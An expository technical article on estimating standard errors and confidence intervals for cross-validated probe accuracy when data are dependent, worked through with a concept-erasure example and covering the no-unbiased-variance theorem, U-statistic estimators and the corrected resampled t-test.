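# Uncertainty estimates for cross-validated probe accuracy under dependent data

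## Probes, folds and the sources of uncertainty in a probe's accuracy

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they carry some concept, such as the part of speech of a word or the sentiment of a sentence. Researchers usually judge this by the probe's accuracy on examples outside its training data, which they estimate with cross-validation, where every example takes a turn as test data. The accuracy would have been somewhat different with other texts. Researchers usually compute its error bars as if thousands of activations were independent observations. These error bars are often too narrow, because many of the activations come from the same document and the classifiers that score them share most of their training data.

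### Training and scoring a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) formally describes the method. A trained network, called the original model, maps an input to an output and produces a vector of activations at each layer. The probe maps the vector from one chosen layer to a label for the concept. Training the probe does not change the original model. Belinkov traces the idea to two groups who in 2015 trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that represent words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The method has since spread to most kinds of network.

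The commonest probe is linear. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its prediction as

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the activation vector, W and b are weights that training adjusts, and g turns the raw output into class probabilities. A linear probe can succeed only if a weighted sum of the activations separates the classes. Nonlinear probes add hidden layers and can pick up more complicated patterns.

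Each training example, or row, is one activation vector with its label, usually from one token (a word or piece of a word). A document is the text that a group of rows comes from. From here on, we assume 200 documents of 50 tokens each, which makes 10,000 rows, and a binary concept that applies to exactly half of them.

Measuring a probe's accuracy on its own training rows would overstate how well it classifies new ones, since a flexible enough classifier can memorise the rows it trains on. K-fold cross-validation avoids this by testing each probe only on rows it wasn't trained on. The researcher divides the n rows into K equal parts, called folds. For each fold, she trains a new probe on the other K − 1 folds and uses it to classify the rows in that fold. She records a test error for each row, 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. The cross-validated accuracy is one minus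 the average of the n test errors.

In the example, each of the ten folds holds 1,000 rows. Each fold consists of 20 whole documents, so no document supplies both training and test data for the same probe. Each probe trains on the 180 documents in the other nine folds. Suppose that the ten probes together classify 8,000 of the 10,000 rows correctly, for an accuracy of 0.80. This figure pools the results of ten different probes rather than measuring the accuracy of any single one.

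Belinkov points out that a probe's score, such as 87.8, means little on its own. It is often compared with the chance level, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. If nine rows in ten had the same label, a probe could score 0.90 without using the activations. In the balanced example the chance level is 0.50, so a score of 0.80 means that a linear probe can recover much of the concept from the activations. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the original model uses the concept.

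### Concept erasure and the low score

Researchers sometimes want a probe to fail. Concept erasure, for example, edits representations with the aim of making a concept unrecoverable by a given class of probes. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, write that it is typically used to remove social or demographic attributes from learned representations while keeping the representations as useful as possible for other purposes.

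An early method, Iterative Nullspace Projection, uses probes to do the erasing. It fits a linear probe for the concept, takes the direction w along which the probe reads the activations, and subtracts each vector's component in that direction:

h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w.

A new probe may find a second direction that still carries the concept, so the method repeats the step. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs only a single closed-form calculation. It changes the activations as little as possible, in the least-squares sense, while making their average the same for rows with and without the concept. He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* why equal averages are enough against linear probes. The averages are equal exactly when no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function, including the logistic loss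 used to train many probes. This condition is called linear guardedness. The user fits the eraser once on labelled data and can then apply it to unlabelled rows (*LEACE*, 2023).

To check an erasure, researchers train a new linear probe on the edited activations. If linear probes can't recover the concept, the new probe should do no better than chance. He et al. call this check probe-to-chance and describe it as common in privacy audits, where the owner of the data trains a linear probe for the sensitive attribute and looks for a score close to that of guessing. Their score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive row above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Researchers have long taken a low probe score as evidence that a concept is missing. Belinkov quotes a 2018 paper by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema as saying that "low accuracy suggests this information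 is not represented in the hidden state".

A probe's failure to find information does not establish that the information is absent. Barez and colleagues list this inference among the inappropriate uses of probing, because a probe can also fail by being too simple. Akbari and colleagues find that nonlinear probes recover attributes that linear erasers and several nonlinear ones were supposed to have removed. The test can also be circular, according to He and colleagues. A fully optimised logistic probe gives the same score to every row that LEACE was fitted to, so its AUROC on those rows is exactly 0.5 by construction and is no evidence about new data. A score on held-out rows does provide some evidence, but it has sampling error and will hardly ever equal the chance level exactly.

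In the example, suppose that the researcher erases the concept, repeats the ten-fold procedure on the edited activations and gets an accuracy of 0.512. The probes classified 5,120 rows correctly, 120 more than expected from guessing. The excess could be due to chance, or a trace of the concept could remain. To tell which, the researcher needs to work out how far such an accuracy tends to fall from 0.5 when no trace remains.

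### Standard errors, intervals and coverage

The standard error is the usual measure of how much a probe's measured accuracy varies by chance. It is the standard deviation of the accuracies that researchers would get if they repeated the whole study many times with fresh data of the same kind. In practice they have only one study, so they estimate the standard error from a formula.

For a proportion the formula is short. If each row has probability p of a correct classification, its 0-or-1 outcome has variance p(1 − p). When the n outcomes are independent, their average has variance p(1 − p)/n, and so the standard error is

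√(p(1 − p)/n).

This gives √(0.80 × 0.20 / 10,000) = 0.004 for the score before erasure and √(0.512 × 0.488 / 10,000) ≈ 0.005 for the score after erasure. These are naive standard errors, meaning that they treat the rows as independent. Another common version divides the standard deviation of the n test errors by √n, which gives almost the same number when outcomes are 0 or 1. A third is calculated from the K fold scores and treats those, rather than the rows, as independent.

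The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above, which gives 0.792 to 0.808 before erasure and 0.502 to 0.522 after. The second interval excludes 0.50, which suggests that the erasure failed by a small margin, but this conclusion depends on 0.005 being the correct standard error.

An interval's coverage is the share of repeated studies in which it contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but the actual figure can be much lower. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated a classification problem with 90 observations and 1,000 features, four of which were predictive, and computed the naive 90% interval from ten-fold cross-validation in each simulated data set. The intervals missed the true prediction error 31% of the time instead of 10%, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach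 90% coverage. The simulated observations were independent, so the shortfall came from cross-validation alone, without any clustering of tokens within documents.

### Three quantities behind one accuracy

An interval's coverage is defined relative to a true value, and "the accuracy of the probe" can mean at least three things. We write acc(g) for the probability that a probe g correctly classifies a row from a new document.

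Most literally, a probe's accuracy is acc(g), the accuracy of one trained probe g with fixed weights. In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, Bengio and Grandvalet use the corresponding measure of loss, the prediction error PE(D) of the model fitted to the data set D.

Someone may instead care about the probing procedure, meaning the kind of probe, the training method and the amount of training data. The quantity of interest is then the expected value of acc(g) over training sets of the same size, with a new probe trained on each. Bengio and Grandvalet call the corresponding loss the expected prediction error (EPE).

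Another quantity is the average of acc(g) over the K probes fitted in the folds. In the running example, each of the ten probes has an accuracy on new documents that isn't known exactly, and the quantity is the mean of those ten accuracies. Its appeal is mostly mathematical. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, note that Bayle and colleagues (2020) built an interval for this average from the individual test errors, and that Lei (2025) gave a stability condition under which the average coincides with the expected accuracy of the procedure.

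The difference between the first two meanings is an old one in machine learning. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, listed nine statistical questions in the field, and one of the main divisions among them is between questions about classifiers and questions about learning algorithms. A classifier is a function that assigns inputs to classes, and a learning algorithm produces a classifier from examples. To illustrate questions about classifiers, Dietterich describes a company that sells an instrument with a built-in classifier for identifying blood cells. The buyer cares how accurate that one classifier is. For learning algorithms, his example is an e-mail program that learns which messages are junk from those its user flags. Every user's filter will be different, so the company has to choose a good algorithm and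 cannot test a finished filter.

Dietterich's other branches separate predicting accuracy from choosing between candidates, and large samples from small ones. With plenty of data, estimating a classifier's accuracy is straightforward: count the correct answers on a separate test set and use the binomial interval. With little data, none can be spared for a test set. Dietterich says the usual approach is then to estimate the algorithm's accuracy and hope that the estimate carries over to the classifier at hand. Cross-validation is one way to do this, but its training sets are slightly smaller than the full sample. In the example, they have 180 of the 200 documents, so 0.80 is an estimate for probes trained on 180 documents. Applying it to a probe trained on all 200 requires the further assumption that accuracy changes smoothly with the amount of training data, which would make the difference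 minor. Dietterich warns that this assumption is false for some learning curves.

Probes can fall on either side of this divide. When a company installs a probe to monitor a deployed model, the accuracy of that particular probe matters, as with the blood-cell instrument. But a claim that a layer encodes a concept, or no longer does, isn't about the particular weights of the probes that produced the evidence. In the erasure setting described by He and colleagues, an attacker has the edited vectors, knows the sensitive attribute for some of them, and trains a new model to infer it for the rest. Erasure has to work against probes that have not been trained yet, so the relevant quantity for the 0.512 is the expected accuracy of the training procedure. That expected accuracy is specific to one training set size, and an attacker with ten times as many labelled documents may do better.

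The section on confidence intervals built from individual test errors covers which of the three quantities a cross-validated score tracks most closely in practice.

### Where the variation comes from

In the running example, the score would have changed if the researcher had tested on other documents, some easier and some harder. It would also have changed if she had trained on other documents, which would have given the probe different weights, or used another random seed, which sets the probe's starting weights, the order of the training data and the assignment of documents to folds. Dietterich lists these three sources and a fourth, mislabelled examples. If a fixed share of the test labels is wrong at random, no algorithm can get its error rate below that share. He treats the statistical side of mislabelling together with the choice of test data.

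Whether a source belongs in the error bar depends on what the error bar is for.

| Source of variation | Accuracy of one trained probe | Expected accuracy of the procedure | Average accuracy of the K fold probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which documents are tested | counts | counts | counts |
| Which documents are trained on | does not count | counts | does not count |
| Random seed, including fold assignment | does not count | counts | does not count |

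The choice of test documents always counts, since every estimate rests on a finite number of them. For one trained probe nothing else does, provided that the test documents are separate from the training documents. Training may have gone well or badly, but the result is now a fixed object, and its luck is part of the quantity to be estimated. (If there are no separate documents and the researcher falls back on cross-validation, the gap between the final probe and the ten fold probes becomes a further source of error.)

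The average of the fold probes has the same entries in the table, but for a slightly different reason. Those ten probes are also fixed once training is over, but each one's test documents are also used to train the other nine, so the test errors are never fully independent of the probes. Leaving training variation out of the interval is therefore an approximation, which works well when swapping a few training documents barely changes a probe.

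The uncertainty in an estimate of the procedure's expected accuracy includes every source of variation, so a standard error taken from test data alone will be too small. Bengio and Grandvalet show this in a setting far more favourable than cross-validation, with no overlap between datasets. They drew ten independent training sets, each with its own independent test set, fitted a least-squares regression with 30 input variables to each training set, and averaged the ten test results. Over 100,000 repetitions, the naive variance estimate was still too low on average, because all the errors in one test set come from the same fitted model and an unrepresentative training set can raise them together. The shortfall shrinks as the training sets grow and the fitted models become more alike.

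Random seeds are easy to forget because much of the theory leaves them out. O'Connell and Speiser, for instance, assume that any randomness inside the training algorithm is either held fixed or averaged out, so their variance formula covers the data and the fold assignment but not the starting weights. The starting weights make no difference to the result for a logistic probe trained to its optimum, but a small neural network used as a probe may reach a different solution with each seed. Barez and colleagues recommend that probing studies report how stable their findings are across both seeds and data splits.

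The naive standard errors of 0.004 and 0.005 account only for the choice of test data, and they are calculated as if the researcher had drawn 10,000 separate rows rather than 200 documents. Dietterich's remedy for the missing training variation is to run the learning algorithm several times and measure how much the resulting classifiers differ. Ten-fold cross-validation does train ten probes, but any two of them share 160 of their 180 training documents, so their scores agree more closely than the scores of ten independently trained probes would.

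## Why the variance of k-fold cross-validation has no unbiased estimate

If the researcher could measure how strongly the overlap between training sets correlates the fold scores, she could widen her error bars by the right amount. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that one run of cross-validation does not provide enough information to do this. They showed that the variance of a K-fold estimate has no universal unbiased estimator, which means that no function of the test errors has an average over repeated studies that equals the true variance for every possible data distribution.

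The theorem holds even when all rows are independent, so it does not depend on tokens from the same document resembling each other. For this section, suppose that the researcher takes one token from each of 1,000 documents. She then has n = 1,000 independent rows in K = 10 folds of b = 100 rows, and each probe trains on 900 rows. Suppose also that the order of the training rows does not affect the probe.

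### Three covariances

The cross-validated error μ̂ is the average of the n test errors eᵢ, one for each row i. The accuracy is one minus μ̂, so both have the same variance, θ. This variance is the sum of the covariances of all ordered pairs of test errors, including each error paired with itself, divided by n². With 1,000 rows, the sum has a million covariances.

The covariance matrix of the test errors has at most three distinct values. The data rows are independent draws from one distribution, so swapping two rows in the same fold, or exchanging two whole folds, does not change the joint distribution of the test errors. Every test error therefore has the same variance, σ². The errors of any two rows in the same fold have covariance ω, and those of any two rows in different folds have covariance γ.

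At an accuracy of 0.80, σ² is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16.

The covariance ω arises because rows in the same fold share a probe, whose quality depends on its training set. Once the probe is fixed, the errors on those rows are independent. ω therefore equals the variance of the probe's true error rate over training sets, so it can't be negative. An ω of 0.0001 means the true accuracies of probes trained on different samples have a standard deviation of 0.01, or one percentage point.

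γ arises partly because probes from different folds share most of their training data (here 800 of 900 rows), and partly because each of the two test rows helps train the probe that classifies the other. Bengio and Grandvalet point out that γ isn't zero even in two-fold cross-validation, where the training sets share no rows, because each half of the data still trains the probe that classifies the other half.

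It remains to count the pairs. There are n pairs of a row with itself, n(b − 1) ordered pairs within folds and n(n − b) ordered pairs across folds. Dividing by n² gives

θ = σ²/n + (b − 1)ω/n + (n − b)γ/n.

The first term is the naive variance. Suppose that σ² = 0.16 and ω = γ = 0.0001. Then

θ = 0.00016 + 0.0000099 + 0.00009 = 0.0002599,

and the true standard error is √0.0002599 ≈ 0.0161. The naive one is √0.00016 ≈ 0.0126. If μ̂ is roughly normal, an interval that should have 95% coverage has about 88%. The correlation between any two test errors is only 0.0001/0.16 ≈ 0.0006, which sounds negligible. It matters because each row has 999 partners.

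### The proof

Bengio and Grandvalet begin by ruling out most of the possible formulas. Take any smooth function of the test errors and expand it as a power series. Its expected value will contain the averages of single errors, of products of two errors, of products of three, and so on. The variance θ involves only products of two, so a formula that is right for every distribution can contain nothing else. That leaves estimators of the form

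θ̂ = Σ Wᵢⱼ eᵢ eⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of rows and the weights W are fixed numbers.

The expected value of eᵢeⱼ is the covariance of the two errors plus μ², where μ is the expected error rate. Let A be the total weight on squares, B the total weight on pairs within folds and C the total weight on pairs across folds. Then

E[θ̂] = A(σ² + μ²) + B(ω + μ²) + C(γ + μ²).

For this to equal θ whatever the values of σ², ω, γ and μ, the weights have to satisfy four equations:

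- A = 1/n
- B = (b − 1)/n
- C = (n − b)/n
- A + B + C = 0

We need the last equation because θ contains no μ². But the right-hand sides of the other three sum to n/n = 1, so no choice of weights satisfies all four.

If we drop the last equation, the square of the cross-validated error, μ̂², is a solution. Its expected value is θ + μ². To isolate θ, the researcher would have to subtract μ², but her only estimate of μ is μ̂, and subtracting μ̂² from μ̂² leaves zero.

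The result also holds for accuracy. Its errors are 0 or 1, so σ² equals μ(1 − μ) and there is one fewer unknown. Substituting this into the equations changes the last one to B + C = −1/n, but the second and third still require B + C = (n − 1)/n. Leave-one-out cross-validation, where every fold is a single row, has no unbiased estimate either. B disappears, but A = 1/n and C = (n − 1)/n would still have to add up to zero.

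### One draw in the direction of the mean

Bengio and Grandvalet also explain the result geometrically. They treat the n test errors as a single point in n-dimensional space and rotate the axes until the coordinates are uncorrelated. The new axes are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variance along each axis is its eigenvalue. Since the matrix contains only three distinct numbers, there are only three kinds of axis, which differ in their variance.

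| Kind of axis | How many | Variance along each | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between rows of the same fold | n − K = 990 | σ² − ω | 0.1599 |
| Differences between fold averages | K − 1 = 9 | σ² + (b − 1)ω − bγ | 0.1599 |
| The mean of all test errors | 1 | σ² + (b − 1)ω + (n − b)γ | 0.2599 |

A difference between two rows, or between two folds, has an expected value of zero, so its square is an unbiased estimate of its variance. The researcher can average 990 such squares for rows and nine for folds. But she wants nθ, the variance along the axis of the mean, and there she has only one draw. Because she doesn't know the value it varies around, that draw gives her no information about the spread.

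In this example, the first two variances are both 0.1599, exactly as they would be for 1,000 independent errors with that variance. The variation within and between folds therefore shows no sign of dependence, although the variance of the mean is 63% larger than it would be under independence.

Reshuffling the rows into new folds and running cross-validation again shows how much the result changes, but Bengio and Grandvalet note that it does not give independent draws. Every reshuffle uses the same 1,000 rows, so if those rows happen to be easier than usual, all of the results will be too high. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, describe the same limit for repeated random splits. As the number of splits grows, the variance of the average falls towards the covariance between two splits and goes no lower, because the data set is finite. The researcher needs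 to know this remaining variance, but the differences between reshuffles measure the part that averaging removes. Eve and colleagues also cite an earlier theorem of the same kind by Nadeau and Bengio (2003), which shows that random splits have no generally unbiased variance estimator that is linear or quadratic in the test losses.

Repeated splitting is still a good way to improve the estimate. On real data, Eve and colleagues found that 20 splits could reduce the noise from testing as much as a test set about 11 times larger would. But repeated splitting doesn't measure the remaining uncertainty, which a researcher could estimate with new data. If she collected ten new sets of 1,000 rows and cross-validated each separately, the variance of the ten results would be an unbiased estimate of θ. However, someone with 10,000 independent rows would normally prefer to use them all in one estimate.

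### The spread of the fold scores

The naive standard error is the square root of S²/K, where S² is the sample variance of the K fold scores. The covariance structure of the scores determines exactly how far off this estimate is.

Each fold score is an average over b rows, so its variance is

V = (σ² + (b − 1)ω)/b.

Two fold scores have covariance γ, because every pair of rows drawn from the two folds does. A sample variance measures differences between scores, and whatever the scores have in common cancels out of the differences. So the expected value of S² is V − γ, and

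E[S²/K] = V/K − γ/K.

The true variance of the average of K fold scores is

θ = V/K + (K − 1)γ/K.

The expected value of S²/K is θ − γ, so it differs from the true variance θ by exactly γ. In the example, the expected value is 0.0001599 and the true variance is 0.0002599. The resulting standard error of about 0.0126 is no better than the one computed from individual rows.

In the proof's notation, S²/K has A = 1/n, B = (b − 1)/n and C = −b/n, which satisfies every equation except C = (n − b)/n. That equation only sets the coefficient of γ, so S²/K is unbiased when γ is known to be zero. This holds if each of the K probes has its own training set and its own test set, with no overlap between any of them. Bengio and Grandvalet recommend the formula for that situation, but it fails for cross-validation because the data are reused.

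Yousef (2019), in *Estimating the Standard Error of Cross-Validation-Based Estimators of Classification Rules Performance*, gives a full proof that the bias is −γ. He expects γ to be positive, since similar training sets should produce similar classifiers, and to shrink as the data set grows. He then tested several versions of the fold-spread formula on simulated data. He was surprised that they did so well, beating the more rigorous estimator he had derived, and he leaves the reason as an open question. His experiments used linear and quadratic discriminant analysis on data with two or four dimensions and 10 to 60 training examples per class. A probe on a vector of several thousand activations can vary much more from one training set to the next than a classifier in so few dimensions, so his results are weak evidence that the formula works for such probes.

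### The sign and size of γ

Since γ can be negative, S²/K can also be too large. The variances in the table can't be negative, which puts limits on γ:

−(σ² + (b − 1)ω)/(n − b) ≤ γ ≤ (σ² + (b − 1)ω)/b.

With σ² = 0.16 and ω = 0.0001, θ can be anywhere from about −0.00019 to 0.0017, which puts the true standard error anywhere from zero to 0.041. At the upper limit, θ equals V, so averaging ten folds is no more precise than testing a single probe on 100 rows.

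*The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2025) shows that cross-validation can reach that upper limit, up to a constant factor. For any number of folds, there is a learning algorithm and a distribution for which it does no better than a single fold, to within that factor. The paper also proves a milder result for every algorithm that minimises its training error. On the worst distribution, the mean squared error of K-fold cross-validation is at least of order √K/n, while n independent test rows would give an error of order 1/n.

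What decides the sign of γ? O'Connell and Speiser separate the effect that a row has on the estimate when it is tested from the effect it has through the probes it trains. For learning methods in which the joint effects of several rows are small, their variance identity implies that

γ ≈ (st + 2c)/(n − b).

Here t is the variance of a row's training effect, scaled by the size of the training set; s is the fraction of training rows that two probes share (8/9 with ten folds); and c is the covariance between a row's training effect and its test effect. The term st comes from the overlap and is never negative. The term 2c comes from test rows that train other probes and can have either sign. Mislabelled rows raise c, because they tend to be misclassified when tested and to damage the probes they train. If difficult rows near the boundary between the classes are especially useful for training,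 c can be negative, and γ is also negative if 2c is larger in magnitude than st.

This can happen with a very simple predictor. Suppose a binary label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the prediction for each row is the average label of all the other rows, and the loss is the squared difference. In any one sample, one label will be slightly more common. The predictions lean towards it, so rows with that label have slightly lower losses than expected and the other rows have slightly higher ones. These deviations largely cancel in the average loss. For large n, the true variance is about half of σ²/n, so the naive standard error is too big.

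The majority rule produces an error in the opposite direction. It ignores the activations and predicts whichever label is more common in the training data, which a probe may also do when they contain nothing it can use. Nachum and colleagues propose it as a test case for theories of cross-validation. Suppose leave-one-out is run on 1,000 rows with random balanced labels. If exactly 500 rows have each label, removing any row leaves its own label in the minority, 499 to 500, so the rule gets every row wrong. The estimated error is then 1.00, while the true error rate is 0.50. Such ties occur in about 2.5% of samples, which raises the true standard error to 0.081, compared with a naive value of 0.016. In a tied sample, every test error equals 1, so the researcher's formula gives a standard error of zero.

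Using fewer folds helps in this case. Nachum and colleagues show that with three folds the mean squared error of the majority rule returns to order 1/n. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026) derives the covariance between folds for this rule by writing each fold's average loss as a constant plus a product of two factors, one determined by the test fold and the other by the training folds. Exact results like these are hard to obtain for more complicated methods, such as a trained probe, whose loss doesn't generally separate in this way.

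Bengio and Grandvalet used simulations to measure how much σ², ω and γ each contributed to the true variance for an ordinary learning method. They used the same least-squares regression with 30 input variables as in their experiment with independent data sets, but ran ten-fold cross-validation on one sample at a time, with training sets of 60 to 600 examples. With well-behaved data, γ contributed substantially to the variance in small samples. In large samples, all of the training sets led to nearly the same fitted model, so the contribution of γ faded and σ² accounted for most of the variance.

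They then added outliers by drawing, on average, one example in twenty from a distribution in which the inputs and the noise had 100 times the usual variance. Now γ contributed about as much to θ as σ² did, even with 20 training examples for every free parameter. γ itself was still much smaller than σ², because the formula for θ divides σ² by n but multiplies γ by (n − b)/n. The two contributions are equal when γ is slightly more than σ²/n, which is about 0.00018 in the example. The authors conclude that ignoring the dependence can produce a bias as large as the true variance.

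These experiments may exaggerate the problem for probes because they use squared error, which has no upper limit. A single outlier can dominate a fold's error, whereas a misclassified row adds at most 1 to the error count. But outliers can still move a probe's weights, and many probes have far fewer than 20 training rows per weight.

Bengio and Grandvalet warn against using the formula for θ to choose K, because changing K changes the size and overlap of the training sets, and with them all three quantities in the formula. If those quantities stayed fixed, the best choice would be two large folds when ω is smaller than γ, since this puts as many pairs as possible within folds, and leave-one-out when ω is larger. In their simulations with 120 examples, the contributions of the three quantities to θ changed smoothly as K went from 2 to 120.

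### Designs that do allow an unbiased estimate

The theorem rules out only a universal unbiased estimator, and the usual formulas are fine for some combinations of data and training method. For example, if a classifier ignores its training data, ω = γ = 0 and the naive variance is correct. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the bias in any particular study, and a slightly biased estimate can still be usable. But a researcher can't tell from her test errors whether her study is one of these cases. When they wrote, Bengio and Grandvalet knew of no theoretical result showing that the bias should be negligible in finite samples. The section on confidence intervals built from individual test errors gives conditions under which the bias vanishes as the sample grows.

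The theorem also applies only to K-fold designs, in which every training set contains at least half of the data. Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues (2013) found in *A U-Statistic Estimator for the Variance of Resampling-Based Error Estimators* that an unbiased estimate of the variance exists when each training set contains slightly less than half of the data. Their estimate of the error rate averages over every way of choosing g rows for training and testing on the others. This makes it a U-statistic, which is an average of one function over all subsets of a given size. It has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate of the error rate for training sets of size g.

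Call the estimate U. Its variance is E[U²] − μ², and the difficulty, as before, is to estimate μ² without bias. The product of two independent estimates of μ would do, because the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. Each estimate needs g rows to train a classifier and at least one more to test it. Two estimates that share no rows therefore need 2(g + 1) rows, and so the condition is

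n ≥ 2g + 2.

Fuchs and colleagues get an unbiased variance estimate by averaging such products over all pairs of disjoint subsets. Ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 rows has g = 900 and would need 1,802 rows to meet the condition. Two-fold cross-validation on the same data would need 1,002.

This approach requires smaller training sets. With 1,000 rows, the researcher can train on at most 499. If accuracy is still rising at that size, her standard error is correct, but it applies to a lower accuracy than the one she wanted to estimate. The training method also has to be deterministic, which excludes probes whose result depends on a random seed.

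Fuchs and colleagues applied the method to 62 normal and tumour samples of colon tissue, with 2,000 gene expression measurements for each. They compared two settings of the penalty in a logistic regression. The condition allowed at most 30 training samples, but they used 26 because the variance estimate becomes less stable as the training size approaches that limit. They could not average over every possible split, so they drew 100,000 random splits for each quantity they estimated. The error rates differed by 0.14, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.35 to 0.07, so the data did not show that either setting was better. A researcher who wants to train on nine-tenths of the rows has to assume a value for the correlation between splits, as the corrected resampled t-test does.

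## The corrected resampled t-test

The corrected resampled t-test uses a value for this correlation that depends only on the sizes of the training and test sets. Nadeau and Bengio proposed the test in 1999, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, for studies that average a score over many random splits of the same data. They published a longer account in 2003.

The corrected resampled t-test uses repeated random splits. A researcher picks n1 of her n rows at random, trains a probe on them and tests it on the other n2. She does this J times, each time with a new random split of the full data set. Unlike folds, the test sets can overlap by chance, so some rows may be in several test sets and others in none. The average of the J accuracies is an unbiased estimate of the procedure's expected accuracy with n1 training rows.

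We keep the example of 1,000 independent rows, with n1 = 900 and n2 = 100 as in ten-fold cross-validation. When tokens from the same document are correlated, the same reasoning applies with documents in place of rows, provided that the documents are of equal length and no split divides a document.

### Why more splits produce more false positives

Let σ₁ be the variance of one split's score and r the correlation between the scores of two splits. (σ₁ is Nadeau and Bengio's symbol, and it is already a variance despite having no square.) The average of the J scores has variance

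σ₁(r + (1 − r)/J).

With r = 0.1, the variance is 0.19σ₁ for ten splits and 0.109σ₁ for a hundred, and more splits cannot reduce it below 0.1σ₁.

Unlike the covariance γ between folds, r can't be negative. Once the data set is fixed, the random splits are independent, so two scores can be correlated only because some data sets give higher accuracies than others. This moves both scores in the same direction.

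The ordinary resampled t-test treats the J scores as independent and estimates the variance of their average as S²/J, where S² is their sample variance. As with fold scores, variation shared by all the scores cancels out of S², so its expected value is σ₁(1 − r). The expected value of S²/J is therefore σ₁(1 − r)/J, which omits the σ₁r term in the true variance of the average.

This makes the test easy to abuse, even by accident. Suppose two probes have the same expected accuracy. On any particular data set, one will almost always have a slightly higher average accuracy over all possible splits. As J grows, the measured difference converges to the difference between these averages, while the estimated standard error shrinks towards zero. The researcher can therefore get a significant result just by running more splits.

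### Deriving the correction

If we knew r, the repair would be simple. The true variance divided by the expected value of S² is

(r + (1 − r)/J) / (1 − r) = 1/J + r/(1 − r),

so multiplying S² by this factor gives an unbiased estimate. But a single data set doesn't reveal r, for much the same reason that it doesn't reveal γ. Nadeau and Bengio put a simple approximation in its place. They suppose that whether a probe gets a row wrong depends on the row and on the size of the training set, but not on which rows are in the training set.

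Each row i then has a single test error eᵢ, which is the same in every split that tests it. Call its variance σ². A split's score averages n2 of these errors, so its variance is σ²/n2. Two splits have correlated scores only because they test some of the same rows. A row has probability n2/n of being in one test set and (n2/n)² of being in both, so two test sets share n2²/n rows on average. Each shared row adds σ²/n2² to the covariance, which makes the covariance

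(n2²/n) × (σ²/n2²) = σ²/n.

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

r = (σ²/n) / (σ²/n2) = n2/n = n2/(n1 + n2).

The correlation is just the share of the data used for testing. It follows that r/(1 − r) = n2/n1, and the corrected variance estimate is

(1/J + n2/n1)S².

With nine training rows for every test row, n2/n1 is 0.111. The table compares the two tests at that ratio. Its last column assumes that the approximation is exact and that the scores are normally distributed.

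| Number of splits J | Ordinary factor 1/J | Corrected factor 1/J + n2/n1 | Corrected ÷ ordinary standard error | False positives of the ordinary test at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.211 | 1.45 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.121 | 3.5 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.112 | 10.6 | 85% |

People often apply the first row to one run of ten-fold cross-validation and the second to ten repeats of it. The factors are the same as for random test sets, but the false positive rates differ because folds don't overlap in the way those test sets do.

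### The test statistic and paired comparisons

To test whether the expected accuracy equals some value a₀, the researcher computes

t = (ā − a₀) / √((1/J + n2/n1)S²),

where ā is the average accuracy over the J splits, and compares it with Student's t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose the researcher scores the erased activations from the 200 documents on ten random splits, each with 180 documents for training and 20 for testing. She again gets an average accuracy of 0.512, and the ten scores have a standard deviation of 0.016, about what independent rows would produce. The ordinary standard error is 0.0051, so t = 2.37. This exceeds 2.26, the 5% threshold with nine degrees of freedom, and she would conclude that some of the concept remains. With the corrected standard error of 0.0074, t = 1.63 and the 95% interval runs from 0.495 to 0.529, so the data are compatible with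 complete erasure against this kind of probe.

The same formula works for comparing two probes. The researcher trains and tests both on the same J splits, takes the difference between their accuracies on each split, and replaces ā and S² with the average and sample variance of these differences. Using the same splits helps because a batch of hard test documents tends to lower both accuracies, and the shared drop cancels out of the difference.

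Comparing probes before and after erasure is usually easy. If accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.512 and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 0.03, the corrected standard error is 0.014 and t is about 21, which is very strong evidence that the erasure removed something. Comparing two erasure methods is harder. If one leaves an accuracy of 0.512 and the other 0.530, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.02, the result is significant under the ordinary test (t = 2.85) but not under the corrected test (t = 1.96).

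The Bayesian correlated t-test uses the same ingredients to answer a different question. It models the J differences as jointly normal with a common mean, a common variance and correlation r, and works out a probability distribution for the mean. With the standard uninformative prior, this is a Student distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom, centred on the average difference and with squared scale

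(1/J + r/(1 − r))S².

With r = n2/(n1 + n2), the model gives the same centre and width as the corrected test, so the 95% intervals are identical. The researcher can also use it to estimate how likely a difference is to be large enough to matter in practice. In the comparison of erasure methods, the probability is about 96% that the first really leaves a lower accuracy than the second, and about 20% that the two accuracies are within one percentage point of each other. These probabilities are reliable only if r is accurate, because the model takes r as given and can't correct it from the data.

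### When the approximation fails

The approximation suits a stable probe, which makes nearly the same mistakes whichever rows it trains on. An example is a linear probe with strong regularisation and many training rows per weight. Eve and colleagues restate a 2024 theorem by Nagler and colleagues under which r converges to n2/n as the data set grows. The theorem requires the loss to be bounded and stable, and the expected loss to approach that of some fixed classifier faster than 1/√n.

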